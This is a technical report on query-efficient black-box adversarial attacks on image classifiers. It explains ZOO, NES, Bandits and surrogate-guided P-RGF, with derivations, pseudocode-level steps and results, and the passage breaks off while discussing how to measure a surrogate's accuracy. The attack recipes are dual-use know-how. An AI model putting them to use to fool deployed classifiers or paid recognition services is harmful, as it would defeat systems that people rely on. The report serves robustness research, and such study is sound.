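# Reducing the number of queries in black-box adversarial attacks on image classifiers

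## What a black-box attack is and why it costs queries

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. With image classifiers, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) shows an almost invisible change to a photograph that switched a classifier's top label from "bagel", at 97% confidence, to "grand piano".

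More exactly, take a classifier *C* and an image *x* whose correct label is *y*. The attacker wants an image *x′* such that

$$C(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|x' - x\|_p \le \epsilon .$$

The second condition keeps *x′* inside the ε-ball, the set of images within distance ε of the original. Most papers measure this distance in either the ℓ∞ or the ℓ2 norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. If pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 0.05 allows a change of about 13 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. In the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change may not exceed ε, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as success, and targeted if the attacker must produce one chosen wrong label. Targeted attacks are considerably harder on ImageNet, the large photograph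 collection used in most of these experiments, because its classifiers choose among 1,000 classes.

A black-box attacker can only send inputs to the target model and read its outputs, whereas a white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly. Bhambri, Muku and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models*, count one query for each input sent and its output observed. The attacks discussed here assume score-based access, in which every query returns the probabilities (or scores) of the classes. From these the attacker can compute a loss *L*(*x*, *y*), a number that rises as the classifier loses confidence in the correct label. The attacker can therefore evaluate *L* at any input, using one query each time, but cannot differentiate it.

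Some services return only the top label. Attacks on these services are a separate line of work and need far more queries. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) needed a median of 2.7 million queries per image with labels alone, against 11,550 with scores. The rest of this report leaves label-only attacks out of the comparison.

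Queries take time and cost money, and sending many near-identical images may hit a service's rate limit. In 2018 the image-recognition company Clarifai charged more than $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries would have cost about $2,400 for one picture. Researchers therefore set a query budget, the maximum number of queries per image before they count the attack as failed, and report the success rate within it. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) set the budget at 10,000, which became the usual figure. Average query counts leave out the images on which the attack failed, so a low average means little without the success rate.

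### Projected gradient descent without the gradient

Most score-based attacks imitate a white-box method called projected gradient descent (PGD). Madry and colleagues made the case for it as the strongest attack that uses only gradients in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. Starting from the original image, *x*₀ = *x*, it repeats the update

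$$x_t = \Pi_{B_p(x,\epsilon)}\big(x_{t-1} + \eta\, s_t\big), \qquad s_t = \begin{cases} \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x_{t-1}, y)\big) & \text{for } \ell_\infty \\[4pt] \nabla_x L(x_{t-1}, y)\,/\,\|\nabla_x L(x_{t-1}, y)\|_2 & \text{for } \ell_2 \end{cases}$$

Here η is the step size, and Π moves the result back to the nearest point of the ε-ball whenever a step has left it. Each step goes in the direction that raises the loss fastest for its length. Under ℓ∞ that direction is just the sign of each gradient entry, because every pixel value can move by the full step at no extra cost. (For a targeted attack the attacker lowers the loss for the chosen label instead.)

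A black-box attacker lacks the gradient ∇*L*, but can measure the slope of the loss along any direction *v* by taking a tiny step δ that way:

$$\nabla_x L(x,y)\cdot v \;\approx\; \frac{L(x+\delta v,\, y) - L(x,y)}{\delta} .$$

This is the finite-difference formula. A smaller δ makes it more accurate until rounding and noise dominate the error. Applying the formula to one pixel value at a time estimates the whole gradient, and PGD can then run as before.

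Inception-v3, the classifier that many of these papers attack, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, which makes 268,203 numbers. Estimating one full gradient takes one query per number plus one for the unchanged image, or 268,204 queries. A single PGD step therefore needs almost 27 times the budget of 10,000 queries.

Chen and colleagues built the first attack of this kind, ZOO (short for zeroth-order optimization, which uses only function values). It measures each slope with two queries, one at +*h* and one at −*h*. This is more accurate than measuring from one side, but a full gradient would have taken 536,406 queries, so at each iteration ZOO picks 128 entries at random, measures their slopes and changes only those. It also searches for a perturbation of 32 × 32 × 3 numbers and enlarges it to full size by interpolation, which leaves 3,072 entries to optimize. With a limit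 of 1,500 iterations, or 384,000 queries, untargeted ZOO fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of 150 ImageNet images. The targeted attack on the bagel image first succeeded at iteration 15,227, which at the same batch size comes to about 3.9 million queries.

### The NES estimator

The next large saving came from giving up on individual pixels. Ilyas and colleagues, in the limited-queries paper, borrowed a method called natural evolution strategies (NES), which measures slopes along random directions that touch every pixel at once. To raise some output *F* of the target model, such as the probability of the chosen wrong label, it works like this:

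1. Draw a random vector *u* with as many entries as the image, each from a standard normal distribution.
2. Query the target model at *x* + σ*u* and at *x* − σ*u*, where σ is small (0.001 in the experiments).
3. Subtract the second value of *F* from the first and multiply *u* by the difference. If *F* rose along *u*, the result points along *u*; if it fell, the result points the other way.
4. Repeat for *n* random vectors, add up the results and divide by 2σ*n*.

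In one line,

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[F(x+\sigma u_i) - F(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i .$$

The attacker then takes the sign of ĝ and makes an ordinary PGD step. On average, ĝ points in the right direction because the bracket is close to 2σ(∇*F* · *u*ᵢ) for small σ, so each term contributes (∇*F* · *u*ᵢ)*u*ᵢ. This is the part of the gradient that lies along *u*ᵢ, scaled by the squared length of *u*ᵢ. The average of these parts over all possible random vectors is exactly ∇*F*, but the average over only 25 vectors is a very noisy estimate.

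With 50 queries per step (25 mirrored pairs), NES made targeted adversarial examples at ε = 0.05 for 99.2% of 1,000 ImageNet images. The median was 11,550 queries, or roughly 230 PGD steps, which is less than a twentieth of the queries needed for one exact gradient. The attack could use up to a million queries per image, so its success rate is a poor guide to how it would do with a budget of 10,000, which is below the median. The paper also describes NES as two to three orders of magnitude more query-efficient than ZOO, but doesn't compare them directly because ZOO minimizes ℓ2 distance while NES worked inside an ℓ∞ ball. The gap is surely large, but its exact size is unknown.

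### Why a poor estimate suffices

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry tested how accurate a gradient has to be for an attack to work. They computed the true gradient for 1,000 random ImageNet images, kept the correct sign for a randomly chosen share of the entries and set the remaining signs at random. They then took a single step of size ε = 0.05 in the resulting direction. With only 20% of the signs deliberately kept correct, this fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images.

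Half of the coin-flipped signs are right by luck, so about 60% of all signs are correct. To first order, a step with every sign right raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. The coin-flipped entries cancel on average, which leaves a fifth of that rise. Because the sum runs over 268,203 entries, a fifth of it can still be enough to change the label of many images. The experiment covers only untargeted attacks and takes the correct signs from white-box access, so it shows how little accuracy an attacker needs but not how a black-box attacker could get it. A real attack also takes many steps, and later steps can offset errors in earlier ones.

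This suggests estimating only the gradient's direction, using a limited number of queries to find a unit vector whose inner product with the true gradient is as large as possible. The natural measure of accuracy is the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient. A cosine of 1 means the direction is exactly right, and 0 means the loss does not change, to first order, along the estimated direction.

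### The √(*k*/*d*) rule

How large a cosine do *k* random directions buy in an image of *d* numbers? Let *g* be the true gradient scaled to length 1, and let *u*₁, …, *u*ₖ be random unit vectors at right angles to each other. The queries reveal the *k* inner products *g* · *u*ᵢ and nothing else. The best estimate is then the shadow that *g* casts on the space these directions span, which is the sum of (*g* · *u*ᵢ)*u*ᵢ. The cosine between *g* and its own shadow equals the length of the shadow, so by Pythagoras

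$$\cos^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (g\cdot u_i)^2 .$$

We can extend the *k* directions to a full set of *d* perpendicular ones. *g* has length 1, so its squared inner products with these *d* directions add up to 1. The directions are random, so each square averages 1/*d*. The *k* measured squares therefore add up to *k*/*d* on average, so the cosine is about √(*k*/*d*). Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021) prove the exact result for the squared cosine in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*. *QEBA* (2020) contains an upper bound of the same form for label-only attacks. NES does not force its directions to be perpendicular, but random vectors in so many dimensions very nearly are.

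For *k* = 100 and *d* = 268,203, the rule gives √(100/268,203), or about 0.02. Mirrored pairs use two queries per direction, so 100 queries give 50 directions and a cosine of about 0.014. Reaching 0.2 would take about 10,700 directions for a single step, which is more than the entire query budget allows.

Measuring the slope along one random direction more carefully does not make the gradient estimate more accurate, because the error comes from the directions that were not tried. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) shows that the variance of an estimate from one random direction is (*d* − 1) times the squared length of the gradient, even when the slope along that direction is known exactly.

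Using the same number of queries for fewer steps with better gradient estimates, or for more steps with worse ones, doesn't help much either. For smooth convex functions, Cheng, Wu and Zhu bound the number of steps by a quantity proportional to *d*/*k*. Each step takes about *k* queries, so the bound on total queries is proportional to *d* and doesn't depend on *k*. This is only a guide, because a classifier's loss is not convex, but it is consistent with another result. *Prior Convictions* proves that NES is close to optimal for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient beforehand.

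That leaves two ways to save queries. One is to lower *d*. If the attacker searches only among perturbations of 32 × 32 × 3 numbers, as ZOO did, 100 directions give a cosine of about 0.18 with whatever part of the gradient lies in that smaller space. But the smaller space may contain no adversarial example. ZOO's untargeted attack on the bagel failed there, and the targeted one succeeded only after Chen and colleagues enlarged the search in stages to 128 × 128 × 3. The other way is to use information about the gradient to choose directions. A single direction whose cosine with the gradient is 0.1 is worth about 2,700 random ones, so even weak information can save many times more queries than it takes to get.

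Another network can provide such a hint. A surrogate model, which some papers call a substitute model, is a different classifier to which the attacker has full access. It may be trained on public data or on labels obtained by querying the target. The attacker can compute its gradients without querying the target, and perturbations made for one network often fool another, an effect called transfer. The reason is less settled. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may be because deep networks generalize strongly and behave almost linearly around an image; two networks that have learned similar features would then tend to have similar gradients. Transfer alone is unreliable, especially for targeted attacks. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the better of two surrogate attacks succeeded 76.1% of the time untargeted and 11.5% targeted, although the surrogate had the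 same architecture as the target. They trained it starting from only 150 images, which may explain part of the weakness. But stronger surrogates have also done poorly. When another group attacked Clarifai with examples made on several ImageNet networks at once, only 18% of the targeted ones transferred, according to Ilyas and colleagues in the NES paper. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, attribute the failures to the lack of any correction, since an attacker who sends no queries can't find out when the surrogate's gradient leads to an image the target still classifies correctly.

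## Bandits: reusing the last gradient and treating neighbouring pixels alike

Even without a surrogate model, an attacker knows that the gradient of an image classifier changes little from one small step to the next and that its values at neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues used these two facts to build an attack that later papers call Bandits. They use the word "prior" for anything the attacker knows about the gradient before making queries to estimate it.

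### Why NES is hard to beat without a prior

They first asked how well an attacker could do with no prior at all. With *g*\* for the true gradient and ĝ for the attacker's estimate, scaled to length 1, the quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat g^{T} g^{*}\big]$$

where the expectation averages over the attacker's own random choices. Each query may depend on the results of earlier ones.

Every finite-difference measurement gives the inner product of *g*\* with one chosen direction. Stack *k* such directions as the rows of a matrix *A*, and the measurements form a list *b* = *Ag*\*. This is a system of *k* equations in *d* unknowns, so when *k* is smaller than *d*, infinitely many gradients fit it. A classical way to choose among them is minimum-norm least squares, which takes the shortest vector that fits every measurement. NES skips part of the calculation:

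$$\hat g_{\text{LSQ}} = A^{T}(AA^{T})^{-1} b, \qquad \hat g_{\text{NES}} = A^{T} b .$$

NES adds up the directions, each weighted by its measured slope. Least squares first corrects for overlap between the directions using the matrix *AA*ᵀ, which has their squared lengths on the diagonal and their inner products everywhere else. If the entries of *A* are random normal numbers with variance 1/*d*, the squared lengths are all close to 1 and the inner products are around 1/√*d*, or 0.002 for an Inception-v3 image. *AA*ᵀ is therefore almost the identity matrix, and the correction changes very little.

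Ilyas and colleagues prove a version of this. With probability at least 1 − *p*,

$$\langle \hat g_{\text{LSQ}}, g^{*}\rangle - \langle \hat g_{\text{NES}}, g^{*}\rangle \;\le\; O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{k}{d}\,\log^{3}\!\big(\tfrac{k}{p}\big)}\right)\|g^{*}\|^{2} .$$

The right-hand side goes to zero as *d* grows with *k* fixed, but at realistic sizes the bound is too loose to be useful. For *k* = 100 and *d* = 300,000, the paper gives a bound of 5/4 of ‖*g*\*‖², although the gap can never exceed ‖*g*\*‖². The equivalence is still sound. By a standard result on random matrices, the eigenvalues of *AA*ᵀ lie roughly between (1 − √(*k*/*d*))² and (1 + √(*k*/*d*))², which is 0.96 to 1.04 here, so the two inner products differ by about 4% at most.

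Least squares is optimal in a limited sense. When *k* = *d* and the measurements carry Gaussian noise, no unbiased estimator has a smaller variance. For *k* far below *d*, the relevant case for attacks, Ilyas and colleagues rely on a 1994 result by Ron Meir that the minimum-norm estimator has the smallest variance among those that fit all the measurements exactly.

The measurements determine the gradient's projection onto *k* directions but not its component in the other *d* − *k* dimensions. If the attacker knows nothing else, that component is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so the best guess for it is zero, as in the shortest vector that fits the measurements. An attacker with some reason to expect the component to point in a particular direction can make a better guess. The optimality result doesn't cover this attacker, whose goal is to maximize 𝔼[ĝᵀ*g*\* | *I*], where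 *I* is the prior information.

Compressive sensing, a technique from signal processing, could recover an image's gradient from few queries if most of the gradient's entries were zero in some known basis. Ilyas and colleagues checked the gradients of 5,000 ImageNet images in a pixel basis and a wavelet basis, and found no significant sparsity in either. The gradients might be sparser in some other basis, but there is no guarantee of finding one.

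### How much the two priors reveal

The time prior is the similarity between successive gradients. To measure it, Ilyas and colleagues ran NES attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and computed the true gradient at every step. The cosine similarity between one gradient and the next was typically about 0.9. Much of the correlation remained when they took far larger steps, up to an ℓ2 length of 4.0, a typical limit for the whole perturbation.

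An attacker never sees these true gradients and can carry over only an estimate. Suppose the estimate has cosine *c* with the current gradient, and its errors have nothing to do with how the gradient changes. Its cosine with the next gradient is then about 0.9*c*. Measuring *k* fresh random directions adds about *k*/*d* to the squared cosine, so an attacker who combined old and new information perfectly would settle where

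$$c^{2} = 0.81\,c^{2} + \frac{k}{d}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad c^{2} \approx 5.3\,\frac{k}{d} .$$

By this rough calculation, reusing the last gradient estimate helps at most as much as making about five times as many queries per step. If the attacker stopped updating the estimate, its cosine similarity to the true gradient would halve in only about seven steps.

The data prior is the similarity of neighbouring pixels. To test it, Ilyas and colleagues cut each colour channel of the gradient into square tiles, replaced every value in a tile with the tile's average, and compared the result with the original gradient. Over 5,000 images, the cosine between the two stayed fairly high even for large tiles, although the paper only plots the curve and doesn't state a value for any one tile size. For comparison, averaging a vector with no spatial structure over 6 × 6 tiles keeps only 1/36 of its squared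 length, which gives a cosine of 1/6. A cosine well above 1/6 at that tile size therefore indicates structure an attacker can use.

### The attack step by step

Bandits keeps a running guess *v* at the gradient and corrects it a little with every pair of queries. The vector *v* starts at zero and carries over from one image step to the next, which is how the time prior enters. Ilyas and colleagues give the pseudocode for the ℓ2 version in full, and each round goes like this:

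1. Take *v* as it stands after the previous round and make a PGD step with it in place of the gradient, which adds η*v*/‖*v*‖₂ to the image under ℓ2 and η sign(*v*) under ℓ∞.
2. Draw a random vector *u* from a normal distribution with variance 1/*d* per entry, and form two opposite probes, *v* + ρ*u* and *v* − ρ*u*. The number ρ controls how far the probes stray from the current guess.
3. Query the target model at *x* + δ(*v* + ρ*u*) and at *x* + δ(*v* − ρ*u*), where *x* is the image before this round's step and δ is small.
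4. Multiply *u* by the difference between the two losses:

$$\Delta = \frac{L\big(x+\delta(v+\rho u),\,y\big) - L\big(x+\delta(v-\rho u),\,y\big)}{\delta\rho}\;u .$$

5. Update *v* using Δ, then start the next round unless the label has changed.

Under ℓ2 the update is simply *v* ← *v* + αΔ, where α is a learning rate. Under ℓ∞ every entry of *v* has to stay between −1 and 1, so the attack uses a multiplicative rule called exponentiated gradients. It rescales each entry to *p* = (*v* + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1, and sets

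$$p \;\leftarrow\; \frac{p\,e^{\alpha\Delta}}{p\,e^{\alpha\Delta} + (1-p)\,e^{-\alpha\Delta}}, \qquad v = 2p - 1 .$$

One can read *p* as the attacker's confidence that the gradient entry is positive. It starts at one half and moves towards 0 or 1 as evidence accumulates.

The attack as printed in the paper needs a few corrections before it can be implemented. The formula for Δ swaps the two losses, which would make *v* point towards lower loss and the image step help the classifier. The listing also divides by the length of *v* in the first round, when *v* is still zero, and omits the projection into the ε-ball and the query limit.

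For the data prior, the attacker stores *v* on a coarser grid, with one number per tile and colour. Before probing or moving the image, the attacker enlarges *v* to full size by copying each number across its tile. Afterwards, the attacker averages Δ over each tile to return it to the grid's size.

Each round of Bandits takes two queries, while NES used 100 queries per image step in the ℓ∞ comparison. A limit of 10,000 queries therefore allowed 5,000 steps for Bandits and 100 for NES. In the first version of the paper, Ilyas and colleagues say that alternating fully between probing and moving the image worked best.

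### What the bandit framing adds to momentum

The name comes from bandit optimization, a branch of online learning. In each round, a player chooses an action and learns the loss of only that action. The loss function may change from round to round. In the attack, the action is the current guess of the gradient, and its loss is minus the inner product of that guess with the true gradient. The attacker can't compute this loss exactly but can estimate it with finite differences.

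How far does this differ from momentum, the ordinary practice of adding past gradients to the present one? In the simplest case, hardly at all. Suppose the classifier's loss is exactly linear near *x*, with gradient *g*. The *v* in the two probes then cancels, and

$$\Delta = 2\,(g\cdot u)\,u .$$

Apart from a constant, this is a single term of the NES sum. The additive update therefore piles up NES terms from all rounds so far, which is momentum without any decay. The ℓ∞ rule looks more elaborate, but each update adds 2αΔ to the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Starting from zero, this works out to

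$$v_t = \tanh\!\Big(\alpha \sum_{i\le t} \Delta_i\Big) .$$

The image step uses only the signs of *v*, and the hyperbolic tangent doesn't change signs. So on a linear loss, the exponentiated rule moves the image exactly as plain addition would.

The bandit framing differs from ordinary momentum when the loss is not linear in *v*. In later versions of the paper, Ilyas and colleagues divide the guess by its length, so the bandit loss is −⟨∇*L*, *v*/‖*v*‖⟩. The slope of this loss with respect to *v* involves only the part of ∇*L* at right angles to *v*. Updates therefore correct the direction of *v*, and a measurement that points the same way as *v* leaves it unchanged, whereas ordinary momentum would still add it. The printed pseudocode for the probes omits the division, although the definition of the loss includes it. The probes are also taken slightly ahead of the image, at *x* + δ*v*, so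 they measure slopes near where the next step will go.

Bandit theory also helps with the attack's design. It deals with noisy feedback about a loss that keeps changing, which is what the attacker faces as the image changes, and it permits a small update after every pair of queries. It offers an obvious way to add further priors, by restricting what *v* can be. Ilyas and colleagues do not use it to derive a bound on the number of queries, so the evidence for the attack is experimental.

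### What tiling should save

The tiles were 6 pixels wide in all the ImageNet experiments. An Inception-v3 image is 299 pixels across, so this gives a grid of about 50 × 50 tiles in three colours, or 7,500 numbers instead of 268,203. If the attacker draws *u* on the same grid, the √(*k*/*d*) rule for 100 random directions gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{100}{7{,}500}} \approx 0.115 \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{100}{268{,}203}} \approx 0.019 .$$

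The 0.115 is the estimate's cosine with the tiled gradient. Its cosine with the real gradient is 0.115γ, where γ is the cosine between the tiled and real gradients. Tiling helps whenever γ is above 1/6 (about 0.167), the value it would have for a gradient with no spatial structure. If γ were 0.5, the estimate's cosine with the real gradient would be 0.058, three times the figure without tiles. Matching that without tiles would take about nine times as many directions.

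Tiling limits the cosine to at most γ, however many queries are used, because a tiled vector can't represent differences inside a tile. This limit hardly matters at a budget of 10,000 queries, since a full-size estimate could not reach even 0.2 with the whole budget. A coarser grid reduces the number of unknowns further but also lowers γ, and a grid can be too coarse for a given image, as ZOO's failure on the bagel with a 32 × 32 grid shows.

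### Results on Inception-v3

In the main test, Ilyas and colleagues ran NES, Bandits with only the time prior, and Bandits with both priors on 10,000 random ImageNet images. The attacks were untargeted, with a budget of 10,000 queries and ε = 0.05 under ℓ∞ or ε = 5 under ℓ2. The mean number of queries covers only successful attacks, so they also report the mean over the images that NES had attacked successfully. Other groups later found Bandits weak at targeted attacks.

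| Norm | Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries, successful attacks | Mean queries, images NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| ℓ∞ | Bandits, time prior | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| ℓ∞ | Bandits, both priors | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |
| ℓ2 | NES | 34.4% | 2,938 | 2,938 |
| ℓ2 | Bandits, time prior | 30.4% | 2,690 | 2,421 |
| ℓ2 | Bandits, both priors | 15.5% | 1,858 | 999 |

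Under ℓ∞, adding the time prior halved the failure rate but slightly raised the mean number of queries, because the mean now included harder images on which NES had failed. If Bandits with the time prior succeeded on every image that NES did, the extra images took an average of about 5,900 queries each. With both priors, the same calculation gives about 2,900.

On the images NES had solved, Bandits with both priors used 2.5 times fewer queries than NES under ℓ∞ and 2.9 times fewer under ℓ2. Its failure rate was 4.8 times lower under ℓ∞ and 2.2 times lower under ℓ2. Ilyas and colleagues give some larger ratios in the paper's text, describing the attack as six and three times less failure-prone and as five times more query-efficient under ℓ2, but the table doesn't support those figures.

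Counting every failure as the full 10,000 queries gives a fairer average. Under ℓ∞, this average is about 3,570 queries per image for NES and about 1,530 for Bandits with both priors. Under ℓ2, it is roughly 5,370 and 3,120. Bandits therefore reduced the number of queries by a factor of 2.3 under ℓ∞ and 1.7 under ℓ2, which is a solid improvement but much smaller than the one from ZOO to NES.

Tiling seems to account for more of the saving than the time prior does. On the images NES solved, the time prior alone cut queries by a factor of 1.4 under ℓ∞ and 1.2 under ℓ2, and adding tiling cut them by a further factor of 1.7 and 2.4. But the comparison omits NES with tiling and no time prior, so it doesn't show how much tiling would have achieved alone. That combination would have been easy to run, since the *blackbox bandits* code, which Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry released with the paper, has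 separate switches for NES and for tiling.

Both savings are also well below those estimated from the cosines, which were up to fivefold for memory and, at γ = 0.5, ninefold for tiles. One likely reason is that the rule of thumb covers a single gradient estimate, whereas an attack on an easy image may need few queries under any method. Another is that only signs matter under ℓ∞, and a tiled step gives all 36 pixels in a tile the same sign. The chosen learning rate may also have combined old and new measurements far from perfectly.

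The gradient estimates were still poor. Ilyas and colleagues tracked the cosine similarity between *v* and the true gradient during the attacks. It was clearly higher for Bandits than for NES, but the axes of their plots only go up to about 0.1 under ℓ∞ and 0.2 under ℓ2. This fits the earlier finding that an attack can succeed with a gradient estimate that is mostly wrong.

### Other classifiers and datasets

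Ilyas and colleagues then attacked two more ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG16, without retuning. The advantage held under ℓ∞, where the failure rate fell from 10.4% to 3.4% on ResNet-50 and from 10.5% to 8.4% on VGG16, and mean queries dropped by about half on both.

The results were worse under ℓ2. On ResNet-50, Bandits had a failure rate of 9.7%, barely below the 10.1% for NES, and on VGG16 it failed more often than NES, at 17.2% against 11.6%. Its successful attacks on VGG16 averaged 594 queries, against 1,244 for NES, but on the images NES had solved, Bandits averaged 1,219. Both Bandits averages can be right only if the second includes images on which Bandits used up its budget and failed. The first is then low largely because it leaves out the hard images. Ilyas and colleagues write that their best method consistently outperforms NES on the other classifiers, but it did not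 on VGG16 under ℓ2.

The conference version of the paper adds a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Bandits cut the ℓ∞ failure rate on Inception-v3 from 22% to 0.6% and the mean number of queries from 1,202 to 602. The failure rate fell less on ResNet-50 (31% to 12%) and VGG16 (27% to 18%).

For the Inception-v3 result, Ilyas and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 299 pixels wide to fit the network and used 10-pixel tiles, so each tile covers about one pixel of the original image. If the attacks worked on the enlarged images, as the description suggests, NES was searching among 268,203 numbers for an image that really has 3,072, and tiling mostly undid the enlargement. The result would then be weak evidence of how similar neighbouring gradient values are in the original images.

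### Sensitivity to settings

Bandits needs no surrogate model or training data before its first query, and some later attacks that learn in advance use it to produce their own training data. Bandits does need good values for the image step, the learning rate of *v*, the two probe sizes and the tile width. Ilyas and colleagues found theirs by grid search on Inception-v3, and the reported query counts do not include that search. An attacker facing an unknown model would have to tune these settings on another network and hope they carry over, which they did under ℓ∞ but not reliably under ℓ2.

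The reported advantage of Bandits over NES, measured as a ratio of mean queries, fell by about half once NES had better settings. In the first version of the paper, from July 2018, Ilyas and colleagues reported a mean of 3,549 queries for NES under ℓ∞ and 1,180 for Bandits with both priors, a ratio of 3.0. They later raised the NES learning rate tenfold, doubled its queries per step and tested on 10,000 images instead of 1,000. The NES mean fell to 1,735 at almost the same failure rate, while the Bandits mean hardly changed, so the ratio fell to 1.6. The Bandits failure rate improved from 7.1% to 4.6% between the versions.

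The results are also difficult to reproduce from the text alone, because two later versions of the paper contain identical results for Inception-v3 but list different ℓ∞ settings for Bandits. The probe size ρ is 1.0 in one and 0.01 in the other, and the image step differs by a factor of two. The configuration files that come with the code are a safer source for these settings.

Bandits did much worse in a recent test. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, ran the untargeted attack against five standard ImageNet classifiers, with 100 images for each. It succeeded on 25% of images for ResNet-50, compared with the 96.6% that Ilyas and colleagues had reported. The success rate was 28% for a vision transformer, 37% for ResNet-18, 47% for AlexNet and 49% for VGG-16. In the same test, SimBA, which tries fixed directions one at a time, succeeded on 43% to 85% of images, and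 Square Attack, which changes random square patches, succeeded on 81% to 100%.

Part of the drop comes from the smaller ε, which was 8/255, or 0.031, instead of 0.05. Bandits also had a budget of 5,000 iterations, against 10,000 for the other two attacks, but a shortage of queries was probably not the main problem. Tariolle and Yger report a mean of 3,254 iterations, counting each failure as 5,000. Since 62.8% of the runs failed, the successful ones must have averaged only about 300. Most runs thus succeeded early or not at all, and a larger budget might have helped few of the failed runs. Tariolle and Yger do not list their learning rates or probe sizes, so poor settings may explain the failures. Their results are better evidence that Bandits is hard to use without tuning than that its two priors no longer work.

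Tariolle and Yger tested whether an untargeted attack does better if it switches early to the wrong class currently in the lead. Switching helped SimBA, and it helped Square Attack when that attack used a loss based only on the correct class. With Bandits, overall success fell from 37% to 34%. They conclude that gradient estimation already supplies the direction that the switch is meant to add. Another possible explanation is the time prior. At the switch, *v* still holds a gradient estimate for the old objective, and the attack has to use queries to correct it. Resetting *v* at the switch would be a simple way to test this.

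## P-RGF: sampling near the gradient of a surrogate model

Bandits uses earlier queries and the regularity of images to guide its gradient estimate. An attacker with a surrogate model has a more specific guide, the surrogate's gradient at the current image, which can be computed without querying the target. Cheng and colleagues used this gradient in their 2019 attack, prior-guided random gradient-free estimation (P-RGF). At each step, P-RGF estimates how closely the surrogate's gradient matches the target's and relies on it more when the match is closer.

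### The plain estimator

The starting point is the random gradient-free (RGF) estimator:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{L(x+\sigma u_i,\,y)-L(x,y)}{\sigma}\;u_i ,$$

where the *u*ᵢ are random unit vectors and σ is small. It resembles NES but measures each slope from one side only, with one query per direction plus a single query at *x* that all the directions share. The same number of queries therefore covers almost twice as many directions, which raises the cosine by a factor of about √2.

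### Mixing the surrogate's direction into every probe

Let *v* be the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, and let α be its cosine with the target's true gradient. P-RGF replaces each random direction with

$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\;v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\;r_i ,$$

where *r*ᵢ is a random unit vector at right angles to *v*. To make *r*ᵢ, the attacker draws a random vector, subtracts its component along *v* and rescales the rest to length 1. By Pythagoras, *u*ᵢ then also has length 1.

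The weight λ, between 0 and 1, controls how tightly the probes cluster around *v*. At λ = 1 every probe equals *v*, and at λ = 0 no probe has any component along *v*. At λ = 1/*d* the probes are no more concentrated along *v* than along any other direction, as in plain RGF. When the attacker averages the *k* terms, the components along *v* add up, while the random components point in *k* different directions. A larger λ therefore moves the estimate closer to *v*.

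Cheng and colleagues choose λ to minimize the expected squared distance between the true gradient and the estimate. They allow any rescaling of the estimate, since PGD uses only its direction. This amounts to maximizing

$$F(\lambda)=\frac{\big(\lambda\alpha^2+\mu(1-\alpha^2)\big)^2}{\big(1-\tfrac1k\big)\big(\lambda^2\alpha^2+\mu^2(1-\alpha^2)\big)+\tfrac1k\big(\lambda\alpha^2+\mu(1-\alpha^2)\big)},\qquad \mu=\frac{1-\lambda}{d-1},$$

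and √*F* is approximately the cosine that the attacker can expect. The best weight has a closed form:

$$\lambda^*=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \alpha^2\le \dfrac{1}{d+2k-2}\\[10pt] \dfrac{(1-\alpha^2)\big(\alpha^2(d+2k-2)-1\big)}{2\alpha^2dk-\alpha^4d(d+2k-2)-1} & \text{in between}\\[12pt] 1 & \text{if } \alpha^2\ge \dfrac{2k-1}{d+2k-2}\end{cases}$$

The lower threshold is close to 1/*d*, the average squared cosine of a single random direction, so a surrogate no better than chance gets no weight. The upper threshold is about 2*k*/*d*, twice the squared cosine that *k* random directions provide. Above the upper threshold, P-RGF uses *v* as its gradient estimate and sends no probes.

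### A good surrogate and a useless one

For Inception-v3, *d* is 268,203, and Cheng and colleagues used *k* = 50. The thresholds then correspond to α = 0.0019 and α = 0.0192.

Suppose the surrogate is good, with α = 0.1. This is far above the upper threshold, so λ\* = 1 and the attack steps along *v*. This gives a cosine of 0.1 without any probes, whereas 50 random directions would give about 0.014.

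Now suppose the surrogate is useless, with α = 0.001. This is below the lower threshold, so λ\* = 0 and the attack sends 50 probes at right angles to *v*. The expected cosine is about 0.014, the same as for plain RGF. The only extra queries are those used to find out that the surrogate is useless.

Between the thresholds, mixing the surrogate gradient with random directions helps only a little. At α = 0.015, the formula gives λ\* ≈ 0.025 and an expected cosine of 0.0163, compared with 0.015 for the surrogate alone. For images of this size, λ\* therefore mostly switches between using the surrogate and ignoring it. It switches to the surrogate even at a very low cosine because random probing does so poorly.

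### Measuring α

The attacker can't compute α directly, since it depends on the target's gradient:

$$\alpha=\frac{v\cdot\nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|_2}.$$

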